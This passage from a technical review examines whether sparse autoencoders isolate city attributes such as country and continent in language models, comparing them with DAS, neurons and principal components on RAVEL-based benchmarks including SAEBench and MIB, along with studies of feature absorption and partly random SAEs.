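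Layer 1 of GPT-2 small is, in relative depth, well before the point where general features appeared in Llama2-7B, and layer 5 is near the best point. So the DAS score at layer 1 deserves more suspicion than the one at layer 5, though relative depths may not correspond in such different models.

Chaudhary and Geiger chose the random split to give the SAEs the best chance of success, which is a reasonable defence of the negative result. An SAE that can't separate the facts for cities used to train its mask is unlikely to do better on new cities, so an unusually hard test doesn't explain the low scores.

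The random split helps both DAS and the SAE, but it probably helps DAS more, because DAS learns a whole rotation while the SAE's features stay fixed. The DAS skyline may therefore be too high. Part of the gap of more than 20 points between DAS and the OpenAI SAE could come from DAS fitting the vectors of the 40 cities used in both training and testing. An SAE trained on general text would not be expected to contain directions that work only for those cities. Training on 30 cities and testing on the other 10 would show how much of the gap remains.

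Early SAE features may also be unsuited to this task. Bloom describes a feature that fires on the token "c", where the tokenizer has split a word, as fairly typical of layer 2. If an early SAE has a feature for the token "Paris", swapping it will change the country and the continent together, because a mask can't split a single feature. The model may also not yet have determined which facts about Paris are relevant. A low score would then reflect the layer's depth as much as the SAEs themselves.

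### One model and one pair of facts

None of the scores has an error bar, and the reported computing time covers only one run for each combination of layer, method and target. If each target's test set holds 320 swaps, a fifth of the 1,600, an accuracy near 48 percent has a standard error of about 3 points and a disentangle score near 72 has one of about 1.5. The true uncertainty is larger because the swaps reuse the same 40 cities. The OpenAI SAE and the neurons differ by only one to three points, so the study doesn't show which is better. DAS leads both by far too much for sampling noise to explain.

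The reconstruction figures come from even less data. The fractions in the appendix are all multiples of 1/112 for one set and 1/128 for the other, which suggests that the sets contain about 112 and 128 prompts.

Country and continent are also an awkward pair to test, because changing only the country can leave the model with two answers that can't both be true. DAS did this in over 90 percent of cases, so GPT-2 small evidently doesn't force the two answers to agree, at least for these cities. An SAE feature for "in Japan" that also made the model answer Asia would score lower on this test, although many people would consider it a good feature.

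Other pairs of facts might give different results. Huang and colleagues could separate Llama2-7B's knowledge of language from its knowledge of continent, but they could not separate country from language, even with training aimed at isolating them. Latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods they tried, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

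Chaudhary and Geiger list few limitations. They wanted to repeat the test on larger models with public SAEs, naming Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Pythia. They also wanted to add RAVEL attributes, such as language and gender, for models with more factual knowledge than GPT-2 small.

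## The same test on larger models and newer autoencoders, 2025 and 2026

Other researchers did much of that follow-up within about seven months. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made RAVEL one of eight metrics for comparing SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and drew their main conclusions from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and a 2,304-dimensional residual stream.

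For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that the model handled best. The entities were cities, whose attributes were country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, whose attributes were country of birth, field and gender. They selected SAE features with Chaudhary and Geiger's learned mask, which they trained on 7,000 examples and tested on 3,000.

### Absorption and nested dictionaries

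Some newer SAEs address feature absorption, a problem that directly affects attempts to separate a city's country from its continent. India is in Asia, so an SAE with one feature for each would need both active on "Mumbai". Training for sparsity discourages that. Instead, the India feature can come to represent Asia as well, while the Asia feature stays off for Indian cities. Copying the India feature into the representation of another city then changes both the country and the continent.

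Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, showed that both common ways of enforcing sparsity encourage absorption. If the Asia direction needs an activation of 3, and the part specific to India, at right angles to it, needs 4, two separate features incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7 under the usual method, while one merged feature incurs only √(3² + 4²) = 5. In a top-k SAE, merging uses one of the $k$ allowed active features instead of two, which leaves the other free to represent something else. To reduce absorption, Jin and colleagues add a penalty, computed over a whole batch of inputs, that is lower when a concept stays in one feature than when it is spread over several similar ones.

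The Matryoshka SAE uses nested sets of features, each containing the smaller ones, and each set has to reconstruct the vector on its own. The smallest set has little room for anything but general concepts, so specific features are less able to take over representing those concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores in the usual range of sparsity, roughly 40 to 200 active features, even though they reconstructed the vectors slightly worse than the top-k designs. Standard ReLU SAEs, the kind Bloom released for GPT-2 small, scored below all the other types. Chaudhary and Geiger had also found in 2024 that a top-k SAE scored higher than the standard kind. Together, these results give some support to their suggestion that RAVEL scores track progress in SAE design.

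Scores also rose as the SAEs became less sparse, and the best results came with more than 400 active features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active feature. But having more active features also gives the mask more options, which could raise the score even if no individual feature were better.

The benchmark ranks SAEs against one another and compares them with principal components and a supervised skyline, a rotation and a mask trained together, which reached 0.87. These comparisons don't show whether the best SAE beats the model's own neurons.

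A result from Karvonen and colleagues weakens the worry that reconstruction damage explains low scores. When they added the unreconstructed part of the vector back after each swap, the disentangle score often fell by about 0.02, so they left this step out. The score probably fell because the leftover part still holds facts about the base city, which work against the change. Repairing the damage would therefore not have raised these SAEs' scores to the skyline, though it might matter more for SAEs with errors as large as some in GPT-2 small.

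### Neurons against SAEs on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison a month later in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks tests how well a method finds the part of a hidden vector that carries a given variable, and one set of variables comes from RAVEL's cities. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

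The researchers selected neurons, principal components and SAE features with the same kind of mask as in 2024 but changed the test in several ways. They added the reconstruction error back and included a swap of the full vector. Half of the source texts were Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking about any attribute, so those vectors contained no information about a coming question. The researchers also tried two positions in the prompt, the end of the city's name and the last token, and kept the better one at each layer.

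The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B, continent | Gemma-2 2B, country | Gemma-2 2B, language | Llama-3.1 8B, continent | Llama-3.1 8B, country | Llama-3.1 8B, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
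| SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons. On average, the SAEs trail by one to four points in every column. Gaps that small could partly reflect how well each mask trained. At the best layer in Gemma, the SAE is one point ahead for continent and language but nine points behind for country. SAE features also trailed on a task that didn't involve cities, which was to find where a model stores its answer to a multiple-choice science question. In Gemma, neurons averaged 82 on this task and SAE features averaged 70.

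Half of the prompts ask about the targeted attribute and half about another one, and the researchers kept only prompts that the model answers correctly. A mask that selects nothing leaves the model unchanged, so it would score at least 50. The SAE averaged 49 for country in Gemma, so the training of its mask must have gone wrong at some layers.

The floor may be much higher for continent. If a third of the city pairs shared a continent, swapping nothing would score about 67, roughly the same as the neurons' 66. Running that empty swap would measure the floor, which the full-vector swap doesn't do.

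DAS leads the SAEs by 8 to 11 points on average, whereas in GPT-2 small it led the best SAE by more than 20. Its best score here is 85, compared with about 95 on the forty cities. That fits the suspicion that DAS partly fitted those forty cities, though the models and prompts differ too much to be sure.

MIB is not a fully independent replication, because Geiger shares first authorship with Mueller, the first author of RAVEL is also on the paper, and the masking method is the same. It adds evidence from two larger models, better SAEs and many more cities, and the neurons remained competitive with the SAE features throughout.

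The supervised scores soon rose further. The organisers of a workshop on interpreting language models ran a public competition on MIB. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team entered the track on variables, with two extensions of DAS. Both pass the rotated features through a non-linear function during training, and one also adds a small neural network.

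On Llama-3.1, the simpler version averaged 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language, 9 to 12 points above DAS. The version with the extra network did no better on these attributes. SAE features now trail the best supervised method by 17 to 20 points. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear map can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use. Raising the skyline with more flexible maps therefore makes it a less reliable measure of what an SAE has missed.

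### SAEs with random parts

A high RAVEL score may be only weak evidence that an SAE is good, even though a low score is evidence against it. Korznikov and colleagues, who showed on synthetic data that an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features, also trained SAEs on real models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. If RAVEL scores depend on learned features, these SAEs should score clearly lower than normal ones.

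They built three versions with restricted training. The first has a frozen decoder, so its feature directions stay random and training can only change which inputs make each feature fire. The second has a frozen encoder, so the patterns that trigger each feature are largely random. The third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move only as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stays at 0.8 or above.

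These are the RAVEL scores for one SAE design with about 160 active features, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The main result is that the layer 12 scores of 0.73 and 0.72 are indistinguishable, given standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. At the other two sites, every version scores about the same as an empty swap would, so those results don't show whether trained SAEs do better than random ones. By layer 19, Gemma's knowledge may already have moved away from the city's name, as seems to happen in GPT-2 small after layer 7.

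Only the soft-frozen version matches the trained SAE, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so training can align each feature with a useful direction about thirty times as strongly as chance would.

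Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen SAE has essentially no chance of containing any given concept's exact direction, but a swap doesn't need one because it can combine features that each point partly that way. Suppose ten features each have a component of 0.6 along the "country" direction and 0.8 along unrelated random directions. If the experimenter copies all ten and their values change equally, the "country" components add up to 6. The random components largely cancel, leaving about 2.5 (0.8 × √10), so the combined change is mostly about the country even though each feature alone is mostly noise.

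Tightening the constraint lowers the score only gradually, to 0.71 when the cosine has to stay above 0.9 and 0.68 when it has to stay above 0.95. If the directions can't move at all, the score drops to about 0.55. So learning the directions clearly helps, but a little of it is enough. A good RAVEL score shows that some combination of an SAE's features can change a fact fairly cleanly, but not that any one of them represents the country.

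### Using the masks to choose features

These combinations contain many features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used the masks to find features tied to a city's country in three of the Gemma SAEs from SAEBench, each with about 65,000 features. The masks selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE (about a fifth of the total), 2,828 in the top-k SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE.

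Many of those features may have been selected without contributing anything, because the 2024 version of the mask has no penalty for selecting a feature that is off for both cities. When Hoang and colleagues kept only features that were active in at least eight of their examples, the ReLU selection shrank by about 40 percent and the other two by more than half.

They then removed the remaining features from the SAE's reconstruction one at a time, in many different prompts, and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. The change rarely pointed in the same direction each time, as it would if the feature worked like a simple control knob. Features tied to the country often had effects confined to a few dimensions, but usually more than one.

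This use of the masks compares groups of SAE features with each other, so it doesn't require SAE features to outperform neurons. It still assumes that the masks pick features that matter to the model. A soft-frozen SAE can do just as well on RAVEL, so running the same analysis on one would be a useful control.

### Known and unknown concepts

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for SAE-based interpretability. Critics argue that SAEs should beat simple baselines on concepts people already know, because people can check those answers. If an SAE can't isolate the country a city is in, they see little reason to trust it to find concepts nobody has thought of.

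These papers also cite evidence from tests other than RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues describe an earlier test on GPT-2 small by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who built a supervised dictionary from existing knowledge of how the model works out who receives an object in a sentence, and judged SAEs against it. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. Mueller and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, where SAEs also performed poorly against simple methods.

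Supporters of SAEs can answer that this is the wrong comparison. DAS needs labels, so it can't find a concept that no one had in mind, whereas an SAE produces tens of thousands of candidates without any. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of an SAE's features. An SAE that does poorly on a test about countries could still reveal something important elsewhere.

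This accounts well for the gap between SAEs and DAS, but it doesn't explain why SAEs do no better than neurons, which the experimenters selected with the same mask and labels. If SAE features were better units in general, they should have outperformed neurons.

The evidence that SAEs discover concepts the model uses is mixed so far. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well SAE features can be described by having one language model write a description of each feature and another use it to predict which texts would activate the feature. SAE features scored far higher than neurons, principal components or residual-stream coordinates. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test, soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that training has found a concept the model uses.

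Sparse probing raises a similar doubt. In this test, the experimenter picks the one feature that best predicts a label, such as the topic of a news article. At layer 12 of Gemma, the best single coordinate of the residual stream reached an accuracy of 0.65 in the SAEBench tests. In the random-baseline study, a fully trained SAE reached 0.72 and one with a frozen decoder reached 0.69. Those SAEs had 32 times as many features as the stream has coordinates, so much of their lead may come from having more candidates. The benefit of training was clearer with five features, where the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best frozen one scored 0.80.

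Another difficulty is that SAEs can miss rare concepts. In the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. If a researcher is looking for something unexpected in a model, it may well be rare.

The strongest result for the supporters comes from the other half of the study by Hoang and colleagues, which looked for features that help a model follow rules given in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model has to give the label for the set it finds in a new list. The researchers kept every feature that was active in at least 90 percent of the examples and recurred across different versions of the task, rather than training a mask on labelled swaps. Nine features in the top-k SAE met both criteria.

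On examples the model had originally answered correctly, switching off those nine features cut its accuracy from 100 percent to 18 percent. Switching off nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 94 percent on average. The rule for finding the original nine relies on features being off most of the time, so it wouldn't work on residual-stream coordinates.

Hoang and colleagues still chose the tasks, so they did not find a concept that nobody was looking for. They also compared the nine features with other SAE features, not with directions found by another method. A follow-up study could work out what the nine features have in common, write labelled examples of it and run DAS on them. DAS would then be testing a hypothesis that came from the SAE, and a soft-frozen SAE could be used to check how often plausible hypotheses turn up by chance.
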